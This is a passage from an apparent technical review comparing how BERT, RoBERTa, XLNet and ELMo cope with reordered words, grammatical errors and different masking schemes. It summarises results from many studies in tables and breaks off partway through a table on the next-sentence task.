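XLNet's permutation objective changes only the order of prediction, and the model never trains on shuffled sentences. Moradi and Samwald suggest that the objective may let XLNet "still capture the context" when some words appear in a different order, which is an easy inference from the name. Yang and colleagues warn against this reading when they compare XLNet with earlier "orderless" models, writing that the term "does not mean that the input sequence can be randomly permuted".

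The difference is easier to see if a text is written as a set of words paired with their positions:

$$X=\{(w_1,1),(w_2,2),\dots,(w_T,T)\}.$$

In permutation training, the network predicts the word at one position from some subset of the other pairs in $X$. Rearranging the text produces a different set,

$$X_\sigma=\{(w_{\sigma(1)},1),(w_{\sigma(2)},2),\dots,(w_{\sigma(T)},T)\},$$

where $\sigma(i)$ is the original position of the word that now stands at position $i$. In the question about eye color, the pairs (eye, 6) and (color, 7) become (color, 6) and (eye, 7). XLNet's training covers many subsets of $X$ but none of $X_\sigma$, so it gives the model no direct practice with words in the wrong places.

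XLNet's training could still bring some benefit, because the model learns to predict words from contexts with varied gaps, often with a word's immediate neighbours missing. This might make it rely less on those neighbours and so lose less when they change. But XLNet-large predicts only the last sixth of the words in each order, so its predictions draw on about as much context as BERT's. *Probabilistically Masked Language Model Capable of Autoregressive Generation in Arbitrary Word Order* (2020) varies how many words a masked language model has to recover, so that its training approximates XLNet's.

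With one word deleted, XLNet scores within 0.8 points of RoBERTa on all five tasks, even though training with gaps should also help when words are missing. Each test used only 200 texts, so a small advantage could go undetected, but not one as large as XLNet's lead on word order.

### Text and position encoding as causes

More training text can't explain XLNet's lead over RoBERTa, which trained on at least as much. More text also doesn't seem to help much with word order. RoBERTa trained on ten times as much text as BERT, but their drops differ by at most 1.3 points on any task.

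XLNet's relative position encoding is a better candidate, because it depends on the distance and direction between two tokens rather than their absolute positions. Suppose "most common eye color" becomes "eye color most common". "Eye" still directly precedes "color", so XLNet receives the same positional information about that pair. In BERT, both words get new position vectors, and the network has to compute from those vectors that the words are still adjacent. If "eye" and "color" trade places, XLNet's positional information about the pair changes too, because the direction between them reverses.

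Yang and colleagues trained a set of smaller models that could separate the two causes. All had 12 layers and were trained on the same books and Wikipedia text as BERT. One combined XLNet's Transformer-XL architecture, which encodes relative positions, with BERT's masked-word objective.

| Model | SQuAD 2.0, F1 | MNLI, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 76.3 | 84.3 |
| Transformer-XL with BERT's objective | 79.6 | 84.9 |
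| XLNet-base | 81.0 | 85.6 |

About 70% of XLNet's gain over BERT on SQuAD, and a little under half on MNLI, was present before the change to the permutation objective. These scores are for clean text, and Yang and colleagues did not compare the models on reordered text. If the models with and without the permutation objective lost about equally there, the objective would be an unlikely cause of XLNet's advantage.

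### Pretraining on sentences that really are shuffled

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained models on shuffled sentences. They used the smaller RoBERTa architecture and the same 16GB of books and Wikipedia, and rearranged each sentence so that no word stayed in its original place. A milder version kept runs of four words together. For comparison, they trained one model on normal text without position vectors. They then fine-tuned every model on text in normal order.

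The table includes PAWS, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. The paired sentences share most of their words but often differ in word order. The last column gives results for the pretrained models without fine-tuning, on a test where the model has to give the correct singular or plural verb a higher probability than the wrong one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Pretraining | MNLI | SST-2 | PAWS | Correct verb form |
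|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal order | 86.1 | 93.8 | 94.5 | 91.2 |
| Shuffled, runs of four words intact | 83.8 | 92.5 | 94.3 | 66.9 |
| Shuffled, every word moved | 82.6 | 90.4 | 89.7 | 59.0 |
| Normal order, no position vectors | 63.4 | 83.2 | 57.2 | Not reported |

Full shuffling lowered scores by an average of only 3.3 points on the tasks scored by accuracy. It nearly eliminated the pretrained model's ability to choose the right verb form, so the model had lost a good deal of grammar. Fine-tuning made up for most of that loss on the other tasks. The model did far worse without position vectors, probably because it could not learn about word order during fine-tuning either.

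Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues found in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) that the shuffled text still contained some information about order. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before the tokenizer split them, so the pieces of each word stayed together in the right sequence. Short sentences also kept some of their original word pairs by chance. Ravishankar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from two words' vectors which word came first in a normal sentence. It was right 80% of the time with vectors from the normal model, 72% with those from the model trained on fully shuffled text and 50% with those from the model that had no position vectors.

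They also found tasks on which shuffled pretraining did more harm. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", who "he" refers to depends on who explained the theory to whom. On a group of tasks that included this kind of problem, the fully shuffled model scored an average of 8.1 points lower than the normal one. None of Moradi and Samwald's five tasks depends so directly on who did what to whom.

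The scores in the table are for normal text. Sinha and colleagues also tested models on shuffled text, where models fine-tuned on shuffled text did better than those fine-tuned on normal text. Both results suggest that models learn much of their use of word order during fine-tuning. This is a problem for Moradi and Samwald's comparison because, by their listed settings, XLNet had less fine-tuning than BERT and RoBERTa on all five tasks. On TREC, BERT and RoBERTa went through the training questions 20 times, while XLNet took 6,000 steps of eight questions, or about 10 passes. On CoNLL-2003, the figures were 20 passes and about three. XLNet may therefore have come to depend less on word order. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but it is simpler than the permutation objective and would take little compute to test.

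### Why ELMo loses the most

Moradi and Samwald observe that ELMo, the only LSTM model they tested, is more sensitive to word order than the transformers. Its architecture gives some reason to expect this, because order is built into an LSTM's calculation. If "eye" and "color" trade places, the left-to-right LSTM's state changes at both words and carries the change to every later word, while the right-to-left LSTM carries it to every earlier one. In BERT and RoBERTa, order enters only through the position vectors. Without them, as Ravishankar and colleagues point out, the network would be an elaborate bag of words, a model that registers which words occur but not where. A transformer can approach that state by learning to give position little weight.

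ELMo's weights are usually frozen, which probably adds to the effect. Fine-tuning can make BERT less dependent on word order if a task doesn't need it, but when ELMo's weights are frozen, only the small task network can adapt.

The scores fit this account on TREC, SST and WikiQA, where ELMo has the largest drop by at least two points. On CoNLL-2003, it loses about as much as BERT and RoBERTa, and on STS it loses less than either. Recurrence may make a model more sensitive to order, but the task matters too.

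### Tolerating disorder or ignoring order

A model's performance could drop little on reordered text because the model recovers the intended meaning, or because it makes little use of word order in the first place. Moradi and Samwald designed the test to show whether a system is sensitive to order or relies only on which words are present. By that standard, XLNet's small drop could be a weakness, yet they describe XLNet as handling word order "more efficiently than the others".

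Moradi and Samwald's scoring can't distinguish robustness to reordering from insensitivity to word order. Suppose a favourable film review includes the phrase "funny, not dull", and the program rearranges it to "dull, not funny". The label stays positive, so a model is marked wrong if it responds to the new meaning and right if it ignores word order. Random rearrangement will more often produce nonsense than reverse the meaning. But because they did not check the reordered texts by hand, a high score may partly reward a model for ignoring order.

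Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, measured how well models perform without the original word order. They fine-tuned the smaller versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a compact relative of BERT) and collected examples that each model classified correctly. They then shuffled all the words in one sentence of each example. Guessing would have given the correct answer for 50% of the shuffled examples.

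| Task | Answers still correct after shuffling |
|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 50.7% |
| Does the second text follow from the first? (RTE) | 75.7% |
| Are two questions duplicates? (QQP) | 83.2% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 83.9% |
| Is the review favourable? (SST-2) | 84.0% |
| Does the passage answer the question? (QNLI) | 89.4% |

Performance fell to chance only on the grammar task. Swapping two nouns often made no difference either. According to one passage, Phillips managed Apollo from January 1964 until the first crewed landing. A RoBERTa model correctly classified the passage as answering a question about how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions. It classified the passage the same way when the question was "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?"

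The models appear to use shortcuts. In film reviews, one strongly positive or negative word was enough to predict the label for at least 60% of the examples. In question-passage pairs, Pham and colleagues found 15 attention heads (separate attention calculations within a layer) that matched similar words across the two texts. Switching off those 15 of RoBERTa's 144 heads cut accuracy on the selected examples from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads cut it only to 97.0%.

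Moradi and Samwald's drops also look surprisingly large beside these results. On sentence similarity, Pham and colleagues' models lost less than two points on average when a whole sentence was shuffled, falling from 89.7 to 87.8. Moradi and Samwald rearranged only a few neighbouring words, and their models lost 8.0 to 10.5 points. They used larger models and may have changed both sentences in each pair, but these differences don't obviously explain why a milder change did so much more harm. The unexplained gap is as large as XLNet's biggest lead over RoBERTa, so that lead needs to be replicated before it can be strong evidence for any theory.

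A model can become more sensitive to word order without getting worse on normal text. Pham and colleagues first trained RoBERTa to spot sentences with two swapped words, then fine-tuned it as usual. Its accuracy on shuffled QNLI questions fell from 91.1% to 82.4%. On normal text, it gained about a point on RTE and changed by less than 0.3 points on the other tasks. In *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023) also made BERT-based models more sensitive to order by training them to label shuffled text as invalid.

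### Later tests that include XLNet

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, tested relatives of all four models on MNLI sentence pairs. They made one sentence in each pair meaningless and measured how often the model kept its original prediction. A high rate is bad because the altered text no longer supports any answer. Human judges found 94% of the shuffled sentences meaningless.

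| Model | Predictions unchanged |
|---|---|
| BERT-base | 67.1% |
| XLNet-base | 70.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 71.7% |
| ESIM with ELMo | 75.8% |

XLNet falls between BERT and RoBERTa, which suggests that its permutation objective doesn't make it unusually tolerant of disordered words. But the figures average nine kinds of damage, and only four of them reorder words. The others drop, repeat or replace words, or generate new text, so the average could hide an advantage for XLNet on reordering.

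The ELMo result is harder to reconcile with Moradi and Samwald's. ESIM, an LSTM-based system for comparing two sentences, kept more of its predictions when using ELMo than any of the transformers did. Gupta and colleagues also report that ESIM and XLNet each kept more than 75% of their predictions when only word order changed. Recurrence evidently doesn't force a system to use word order. ESIM matches words between the two sentences, which may give it the same shortcut that Pham and colleagues found in RoBERTa.

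Yu and Ettinger (2020) tested order more directly in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, using 410 pairs of two-word phrases that contain the same words in opposite order. People rate "adult female" and "female adult" as close in meaning (0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1), but "law school" and "school law" as much less so (0.38). A model that captures the effect of order should produce similar vectors for the first pair and less similar ones for the second. All five models' results correlated poorly with the human ratings, and XLNet's correlation was among the two lowest. Yu and Ettinger take this as a sign that XLNet relies more heavily on which words are present. No model's correlation reached 0.3 even when the phrases were placed in full sentences, which are more typical input for these models than isolated phrases.

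This fits the less favorable explanation of XLNet's small drops, which is that it uses word order less. It doesn't mean that XLNet lacks information about order. In *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021) found that XLNet learns to detect shuffled text about as easily as BERT does. XLNet may detect that words are out of place and still classify a question or review from the words alone. Testing this would require examples whose correct answer changes with word order, and the newer work doesn't include such a test for XLNet. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026), for instance, compares full shuffles with swaps between grammatically linked words, but only in multilingual versions of BERT and RoBERTa.

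## Grammatical errors: ELMo, BERT and RoBERTa compared

People learning English are more likely to pick the wrong preposition, leave out an article or write "the train are late" than to put words in a random order. These errors differ from typos because every word is a real word, so the tokenizer has no misspellings to break into unfamiliar pieces. The problem is how the words fit together. In "the train are late", for example, "are" is a common word but the wrong verb form for "the train".

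*Mind Your Inflections! Improving NLP for Non-Standard Englishes with Base-Inflection Encoding* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020) found that BERT's tokenizer keeps forms such as "went", "took" and "danced" whole. An error in tense or number therefore usually replaces one familiar token with another. The tokenizer still matters, because "take" and "took" are separate vocabulary entries, so BERT has to learn from its training text that they are forms of the same verb. When a program searched for the most harmful form of each noun, verb and adjective, BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 83.4% to 58.7%. The accuracy of a second BERT, fine-tuned with each word's base form and inflection as separate tokens, fell only from 83.0% to 76.1%.

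### Eight kinds of error from learners' essays

Yin, Long and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors*, compared ELMo, BERT and RoBERTa, but not XLNet. They modelled their errors on those in NUCLE, a collection of about 59,800 sentences from essays by students at the National University of Singapore, with the mistakes marked and corrected. About 6% of the words contain an error. For each of eight common error types, Yin and colleagues built a confusion set of words or forms that can replace one another.

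| Error type | What the program can do |
|---|---|
| Article or determiner | Swap, add or drop "a", "an" or "the" |
| Preposition | Swap, add or drop words such as "in", "on" and "at" |
| Linking word | Swap, add or drop words such as "but", "because" and "however" |
| Noun number | Exchange singular and plural |
| Subject-verb agreement | Exchange forms such as "grow" and "grows" |
| Verb form | Exchange present, past, progressive and perfect forms |
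| Word choice | Insert one of ten synonyms from the WordNet database |
| Word order | Move an adverb past a neighbouring adjective, participle or modal verb |

They inserted the errors in two ways. In the random version, a program drew error types in the proportions found in NUCLE and put them wherever the sentence allowed. In the greedy search, the program first deleted each word in turn to find which ones most affected the model's prediction. Starting with the most important word, it tried every permitted error and kept the most harmful one. It continued word by word until the prediction changed or it reached a limit of 15% of the words.

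Yin and colleagues measured the share of a model's correct predictions that grammatical errors made wrong. Unlike a drop in accuracy, this share is not reduced when an error happens to make a wrong prediction right.

### How many predictions changed

The table shows the percentage of correct predictions overturned by random errors, followed by the percentage overturned by the greedy search. In MRPC, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in QNLI, it judges whether a passage answers a question.

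| Task | Training examples | ELMo | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 3,700 | 10.0, 60.8 | 3.7, 31.3 | 3.0, 20.5 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 4.6, 37.6 | 4.7, 33.5 | 3.5, 31.1 |
| QNLI | 105,000 | 5.3, 39.1 | 2.3, 25.4 | 1.9, 19.8 |
| MNLI | 393,000 | 7.8, 29.6 | 6.6, 28.8 | 5.7, 20.7 |

Random errors changed 12% to 15% of the words, about twice the error rate in the students' essays, but overturned only 2% to 10% of predictions. The greedy search overturned several times as many predictions while changing only 7% to 10% of the words. As with typos, the effect depends heavily on which words the errors fall on.

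RoBERTa has the lowest rate in every cell, but its lead over BERT does not always exceed the margin of error. On MRPC's 409 sentence pairs, it leads by 10.8 points under greedy search, which is more than the 95% margin of about 6 points. On SST-2, its lead of 2.5 points is within the margin of about 4.5. A more thorough search, which combined and mutated sets of errors over many rounds, brought all three models to between 56% and 59% on SST-2. On MRPC, the rates still differed widely, at 81% for ELMo, 59% for BERT and 39% for RoBERTa.

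The first count used the examples that each model had classified correctly, so it included harder examples for the stronger models. Yin and colleagues therefore repeated the count on examples that all the models had classified correctly. The greedy search changed 46.8% of ELMo's predictions on MRPC, 22.1% of BERT's and 14.4% of RoBERTa's. On SST-2, the figures were 33.9%, 30.0% and 28.2%. ELMo's low scores on clean text thus don't explain its weakness on MRPC.

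Many of the harmful changes were hardly grammatical errors. Between 39% and 50% of the changes in successful attacks on BERT and RoBERTa were synonym substitutions, such as "lots of merriment" for "lots of fun". Agreement errors were the second most common type and word order errors the least common, although these counts partly reflect how many opportunities there were for each type. Not counting synonyms, the successful attacks on MNLI used 1,477 changes against BERT and 1,191 against RoBERTa, but those on SST-2 used 231 against BERT and 257 against RoBERTa. RoBERTa's advantage on strictly grammatical errors is therefore less consistent than the overall rates suggest.

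Some of the changed predictions may also have been reasonable. Two of the researchers classified 200 attacked examples themselves and gave the same answer as for the original in about 88% of cases. In the rest, the added errors may have altered the meaning.

### Frozen ELMo, fine-tuned BERT

ELMo's poor result on MRPC may partly reflect how it was adapted to the task, not just that it is the only LSTM among the three. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of BERT and RoBERTa, but they kept ELMo's weights frozen and trained a new two-layer LSTM with attention on top of it. On MRPC, that new network had only 3,700 examples to learn from.

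Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019), in *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, tested ELMo and BERT on clean text with and without fine-tuning. The next table compares BERT's gain from fine-tuning with the gap between ELMo and BERT under Yin and colleagues' greedy search. For CoNLL-2003, the gap is the difference between the two models' losses in F1.

| Task | BERT's gain from fine-tuning, clean text | ELMo's rate minus BERT's, greedy search |
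|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 6.7 | 29.6 |
| SST-2 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| CoNLL-2003 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| MNLI | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Among the tasks with a figure for how much fine-tuning helps BERT, ELMo falls far behind BERT only on the one where it helps most. There is no such figure for QNLI, where ELMo trails by 13.7 points. Four tasks are too few to prove a connection, and the fine-tuning gains were measured on clean text, but we would expect this pattern if much of the gap came from how the encoder is used. A direct test would be to freeze BERT under the same LSTM and repeat the attack.

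Architecture could still matter indirectly. Fine-tuning lowered ELMo's score on MRPC by 1.3 points. Peters, Ruder and Smith suggest that an LSTM has more trouble than a transformer relating two sentences to each other. If so, BERT's architecture may be easier to adapt to sentence-pair tasks, but that wouldn't mean it copes better with bad grammar.

The training task also matters in question answering. In *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations*, Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020) searched for inflections that would make models fail on answerable SQuAD questions. An older system with ELMo's vectors lost 23% of its clean score, and a BERT fine-tuned on SQuAD 1.1 lost 11%. A BERT fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, lost 29%, because it often responded to a badly inflected question with "no answer". The choice of fine-tuning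 data changed BERT's loss by 18 percentage points, more than the 12-point difference between the ELMo system and the first BERT.

The comparison between BERT and RoBERTa has fewer confounds, since the two share an architecture and Yin and colleagues fine-tuned both in the same way. They suspect that RoBERTa benefits from its larger pretraining corpus, but their experiment does not test this.

### What frozen layers reveal about errors

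Yin and colleagues also ran the same test on all three encoders. For each error type, they took 10,000 news sentences and put errors into half of them. They then froze one layer of an encoder at a time and trained a small classifier on that layer's vectors to tell whether a sentence contained an error. They did not give the classifier the positions of the errors, but it weighted each word by how much it relied on it. They counted an error as located if it was among the two words with the highest weights.

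| Average over eight error types | ELMo | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error detected, input layer | 65.8% | 64.7% | 66.0% |
| Error detected, best layer | 84.3% | 87.8% | 90.4% |
| Error located, input layer | 18.7% | 48.6% | 53.4% |
| Error located, best layer | 63.3% | 79.3% | 80.3% |

Guessing would detect 50% of the errors. The input layers, which have no information about context, do somewhat better, probably because certain words suggest an error even without context. They stay near 50% on word order errors, which no single word can reveal, and even the best layers reach only 71% to 76% on these.

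With the encoders frozen, ELMo trails BERT by only 3.5 points in detecting errors, even though BERT's best layer was chosen from twelve contextual layers and ELMo's from two. ELMo is much weaker at locating errors. Its best layers detect 93% of agreement errors but locate only 49%, while BERT's detect 95% and locate 93%. Perhaps the LSTM's running state carries evidence of the mismatch to neighbouring words, so the classifier picks it up there instead of at the verb.

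Bell, Yannakoudakis and Rei (2019), in *Context is Key*, also froze both encoders and used them in the same LSTM system to find errors in learners' essays. On a measure that penalises false alarms more than missed errors, the system scored 57.3 with BERT, 52.8 with ELMo and 42.2 with neither. BERT and ELMo did equally well on missing words. BERT therefore keeps a moderate lead when both are used in the same system, though Bell and colleagues point out that its larger training text might be enough to explain the lead.

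Detecting an error is different from tolerating it, and the detection rankings are also unstable. In *Probing for targeted syntactic knowledge through grammatical error detection*, Davis, Bryant and colleagues (2022) trained simpler classifiers to mark individual verbs that disagree with their subjects. BERT's best layer scored 0.89, ahead of RoBERTa at 0.80 and XLNet at 0.59. Marking every verb as wrong would score 0.43. Training the classifiers on Wikipedia edits instead of learners' essays lowered BERT's score to 0.73 and RoBERTa's to 0.70.

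Yin and colleagues used BERT's masked-word prediction to measure how an error affects the words around it. They took pairs of NUCLE sentences, one correct and one with a single wrong word, hid the same nearby word in both, and compared the probabilities BERT gave it. Changing "this group of people" to "these group of people" lowered the probability of "group" by 0.41 but barely affected the "of" after it. Agreement errors mostly lowered the probability of the word before the verb, often its subject, while article errors mostly lowered the probability of the words after the article. The errors thus mainly affected words that depend grammatically on the wrong one.

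Detecting an error may also be a step towards repairing it. In *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025) found that the early layers of transformer translation models make an error easier to detect, and that the wrong word's vector moves closer to the correct form's as it passes through the network. They did not test whether BERT does the same, but BERT can learn to tolerate such errors. When Yin and colleagues added sentences from their greedy search to BERT's MRPC training data, its accuracy on attacked pairs rose from 46% to 82%, with almost no change on clean ones.

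### Verb errors without a search

Moradi and Samwald tested two related changes, which they placed at random rather than with an adversarial attack. One gave verbs the wrong number, and the other changed their tense. Changing the tense often leaves a grammatically correct sentence, so it only partly tests the effect of grammatical errors. Each cell gives the drop in points for verb number, then for tense.

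| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 2.2, 1.4 | 3.6, 3.7 | 3.0, 2.4 | 1.2, 3.6 |
| SST | 4.0, 2.1 | 5.3, 5.4 | 4.5, 3.8 | 3.0, 4.7 |
| CoNLL-2003 | 4.4, 3.5 | 4.7, 3.9 | 4.4, 4.0 | 5.1, 5.3 |
| STS | 7.3, 6.9 | 8.2, 7.2 | 7.5, 7.1 | 7.5, 7.9 |
| WikiQA | 3.6, 1.3 | 5.2, 3.7 | 4.3, 2.5 | 1.4, 3.6 |

Outside sentence similarity, the drops range from 1.2 to 5.4 points, compared with average drops of 8 to 18 points over the seven kinds of character noise on the same tasks. Spelling errors also cause much of the loss in realistic mixtures of errors. In *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) used several collections of corrected writing to model such errors and found that misspellings and wrong prefixes or suffixes caused most of the loss in name finding and translation.

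Grammatical errors probably reduce performance more on sentence similarity than on classification because similarity requires a graded score. A small shift in a sentence's vector changes that score, while a classifier's answer changes only if the shift crosses a decision boundary. Changing a sentence's tense can also make it actually less similar in meaning to the other sentence.

RoBERTa's score drops more than BERT's in all ten comparisons, whereas Yin and colleagues found RoBERTa the more robust of the two. RoBERTa still scores higher on the noisy text in nine of the ten, so it remains the better choice for such text. The two studies used different tasks and different sizes of both models. In Yin and colleagues' tests, RoBERTa was ahead by only 0.4 to 1.2 points when the errors were random, and its advantage was clear only when a search chose the errors.

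XLNet's scores drop about as much as BERT's, even though it did poorly in Davis and colleagues' detection test. ELMo, which here has a simple dense layer on top instead of a new LSTM, does not show the weakness it had on MRPC. It has the smallest drop from verb number errors on three tasks, though its clean scores are lower. On all five tasks, ELMo loses more from tense errors than from verb number errors, while BERT and XLNet do the opposite. ELMo's character module may explain this, since "take" shares nearly all its letters with "takes" but only half with "took".

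## Masked-word prediction, dynamic masking and the dropped next-sentence task

BERT and RoBERTa do all their pretraining on corrupted text, which might help them cope with typos and missing words. RoBERTa usually scores higher than BERT on misspelled text, and two of its changes to pretraining may explain why: it uses dynamic masking (hiding different words each time a passage comes up) and drops the next-sentence task. Its name stands for "robustly optimized BERT approach", which refers to how the developers tuned the training, not to noisy input.

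### How training damage differs from real errors

*Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (Wettig, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes masked language modelling as a form of denoising autoencoding, in which a network learns to restore a corrupted input. Typos and missing words also corrupt the input, but they change the token sequence differently from masking.

| Damage | What happens to the tokens | Is the place marked? | Do later tokens keep their positions? |
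|---|---|---|---|
| Masking in pretraining | A mask symbol replaces a token | Yes | Yes |
| Random replacement in pretraining | A random token replaces the right one | No | Yes |
| Typo | Unfamiliar pieces, usually more of them, replace a word | No | Usually not |
| Deleted word | The word's tokens disappear | No | No |
| Repeated word | The word's tokens occur twice | No | No |

The mask symbol makes masked-word prediction easier than reading noisy text, because it shows exactly which position is corrupted. The network can learn to ignore that position and rely on the neighbouring tokens. A typo has no such marker, so when BERT receives nat, ##ue, ##e in place of "nature", the three pieces look like ordinary input, and masked training gives the network little practice at ignoring them. Random replacement is closer to real noise because the wrong token is unmarked, but it affects only 1.5%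 of tokens and always replaces one token with exactly one other. It resembles a slip such as "form" for "from" more than a misspelling that splits into several pieces.

Masking also never changes the length of the input. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) measured how much typos do. At a typo rate of 40%, BERT's input grew by 29.8% on SST-2 and 29.1% on MNLI, and BERT lost 20.4% and 23.7% of its clean accuracy. The paper compared it with PIXEL, a model that receives an image of the text cut into patches. The same typos changed the number of patches by only about 1%, and PIXEL lost 3.5% and 7.2%. PIXEL also learned by restoring masked parts of its input, so the two models' very different losses can't come from one having masked training and the other not. (These are shares of each model's own clean accuracy, which flatter a model that starts lower.)

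Masked training could still help indirectly. It teaches the network to predict a word from the context on both sides, and that context is still available when a word is unreadable or missing. If this training carries over to noisy text, BERT and RoBERTa should lose less performance than XLNet and ELMo when a word is missing, because neither XLNet nor ELMo trained on text with mask symbols or wrong tokens.

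### Deleted and repeated words

Moradi and Samwald tested both missing and repeated words. Each cell gives the drop in points after one deletion, then after one repetition.

| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 15.3, 1.1 | 16.9, 4.4 | 15.8, 4.5 | 11.9, 2.0 |
| SST | 18.5, 4.6 | 19.5, 3.9 | 18.4, 4.6 | 15.6, 7.0 |
| CoNLL-2003 | 11.2, 9.5 | 11.0, 9.4 | 10.8, 9.0 | 10.5, 8.1 |
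| STS | 9.9, 8.4 | 9.8, 9.1 | 10.0, 8.8 | 10.9, 9.0 |
| WikiQA | 13.2, 2.0 | 15.0, 5.6 | 14.2, 3.9 | 12.0, 4.1 |
| Average | 13.6, 5.1 | 14.4, 6.5 | 13.8, 6.2 | 12.2, 6.0 |

The masked models have no advantage on deletions. XLNet's average drop lies between BERT's and RoBERTa's, and all three keep between 84% and 85% of their clean scores. ELMo has the smallest average drop, but it also has the lowest score on the damaged text in every task.

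The deletion test used only 200 texts per task, so it could miss a small benefit. Two models' five-task averages would have to differ by more than roughly three points to stand out from sampling error. XLNet is also an imperfect comparison, because it learns to predict from incomplete context even though its training text is intact. ELMo is a clearer contrast, because each of its LSTMs always receives an unbroken run of words, and it shows no sign of a handicap when a word is missing. But its low scores on clean text make its drops hard to interpret, as they do with typos.

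Repeating words does less harm, presumably because it removes no information. BERT has the smallest average drop and RoBERTa the largest, though both were trained with masking, so masked training doesn't predict the size of the drop here either. BERT's advantage over RoBERTa comes mostly from TREC and WikiQA. On TREC, its drop is 3.3 points smaller, which is within the margin of error of about 5 points if the four scores used to calculate the difference are independent.

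Sperduti and Moreo describe a 2019 study by Yang and Gao in which misspellings harmed BERT much more than added or removed words did. Masking may prepare BERT for missing words, but the tokenizer could also explain the result, since a typo disturbs more tokens than a deletion. Moradi and Samwald's data don't clearly show the same pattern. Deleting one word lowered BERT's scores by 13.6 points on average, as much as the average loss from the seven kinds of character noise.

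### Whether more damage would help

If practice with damaged text is useful in itself, more masking might help a model. Wettig and colleagues varied the masking rate, using a BERT-large architecture and a shortened training recipe. When they raised the rate from the usual 15% to 40%, the model's score rose from 84.2 to 84.5 on MNLI and from 88.0 to 89.8 on SQuAD. At 80%, it scored 80.8 on MNLI and 86.2 on SQuAD. Without any pretraining, the same network scored 61.5 and 10.8.

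But a higher masking rate hides more of the context and also gives the network more words to predict, so each passage provides more training signal. Wettig and colleagues separated these two effects. They predicted fewer tokens than they masked by leaving some out of the loss, and more by using several copies of a passage with different tokens masked in each.

| Tokens hidden | Tokens predicted | MNLI | QNLI | SST-2 |
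|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 84.5 | 91.6 | 92.8 |
| 40% | 20% | 83.7 | 90.6 | 92.9 |
| 20% | 40% | 85.7 | 92.0 | 93.4 |
| 5% | 40% | 86.9 | 92.2 | 93.9 |

Predicting more tokens during pretraining mostly improves results, while corrupting more of the input mostly worsens them. With the prediction rate fixed at 40% of tokens, reducing the share of tokens hidden from 40% to 5% raises the MNLI score by 2.4 points. On this evidence, corruption helps masked language modelling only by giving the model something to predict. Wettig and colleagues also found that BERT's 80/10/10 rule usually did worse than masking every chosen token, so the random replacement tokens, which look most like real errors, didn't help on most tasks.

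However, all these scores are for clean text. Corrupting the input more heavily during pretraining could lower a model's scores on clean text and still make it more robust to noisy text, and I would not expect a test on clean text to show that.

### Fixed and changing masks

Dynamic masking changes which tokens are hidden on each pass through the text, but hides the same share of them. BERT was trained on ten fixed copies of the text, each with different tokens hidden. Training made 40 passes through the text, so the network processed each copy four times. With RoBERTa's dynamic masking, 40 passes would give 40 versions.

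In both schemes, a given token is a prediction target six times in 40 passes on average ($0.15\times 40$). The difference is in how those six are spread. The probability that a particular token is never a target is

$$0.85^{10}\approx 0.20 \quad\text{with ten fixed maskings, and}\quad 0.85^{40}\approx 0.0015 \quad\text{with forty new ones.}$$

BERT therefore never had to predict roughly a fifth of the tokens in its training text, although it had to predict the same words elsewhere.

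Liu and colleagues compared the two schemes with the smaller BERT architecture. Their scores are medians over five random starts.

| Masking | SQuAD 2.0, F1 | MNLI, accuracy | SST-2, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published BERT-base (fixed) | 76.3 | 84.3 | 92.8 |
| Their own version, fixed | 78.3 | 84.3 | 92.5 |
| Their own version, dynamic | 78.7 | 84.0 | 92.9 |

Dynamic masking scored 0.4 points higher than fixed masking on SQuAD 2.0 and SST-2 and 0.3 lower on MNLI. On SST-2's 872 sentences, 0.4 points is three or four sentences. Reimplementing BERT with fixed masks made a larger difference, changing the SQuAD 2.0 score by 2.0 points. Liu and colleagues called dynamic masking "comparable or slightly better" and adopted it partly for efficiency. They expected it to matter more in longer runs or with more text, which this comparison doesn't test.

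Dynamic masking might help a model handle noisy text. A network that sees the same passage with the same gaps four times can partly memorize the answers, and more varied gaps might make it rely less on any one neighbouring word. One reason to doubt this is that dynamic masking adds no new kind of damage. Both schemes produce marked gaps in correctly spelled text, and BERT saw a wide variety of gaps even with ten fixed maskings.

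Liu and colleagues evaluated dynamic masking on clean text, but writers sometimes treat its benefit for robustness as established. *Medical Concept Normalization in a Low-Resource Setting* (2024), which bases its account of RoBERTa on their work, says dynamic masking should "make the model more robust".

### What removing the next-sentence task changed

Devlin and colleagues reported that BERT got worse without next-sentence prediction, particularly on question answering and inference. Liu and colleagues found the opposite when they trained the smaller BERT with four kinds of input. RACE, in the last column, consists of reading comprehension questions from English exams in China.

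| Training input | Next-sentence task | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
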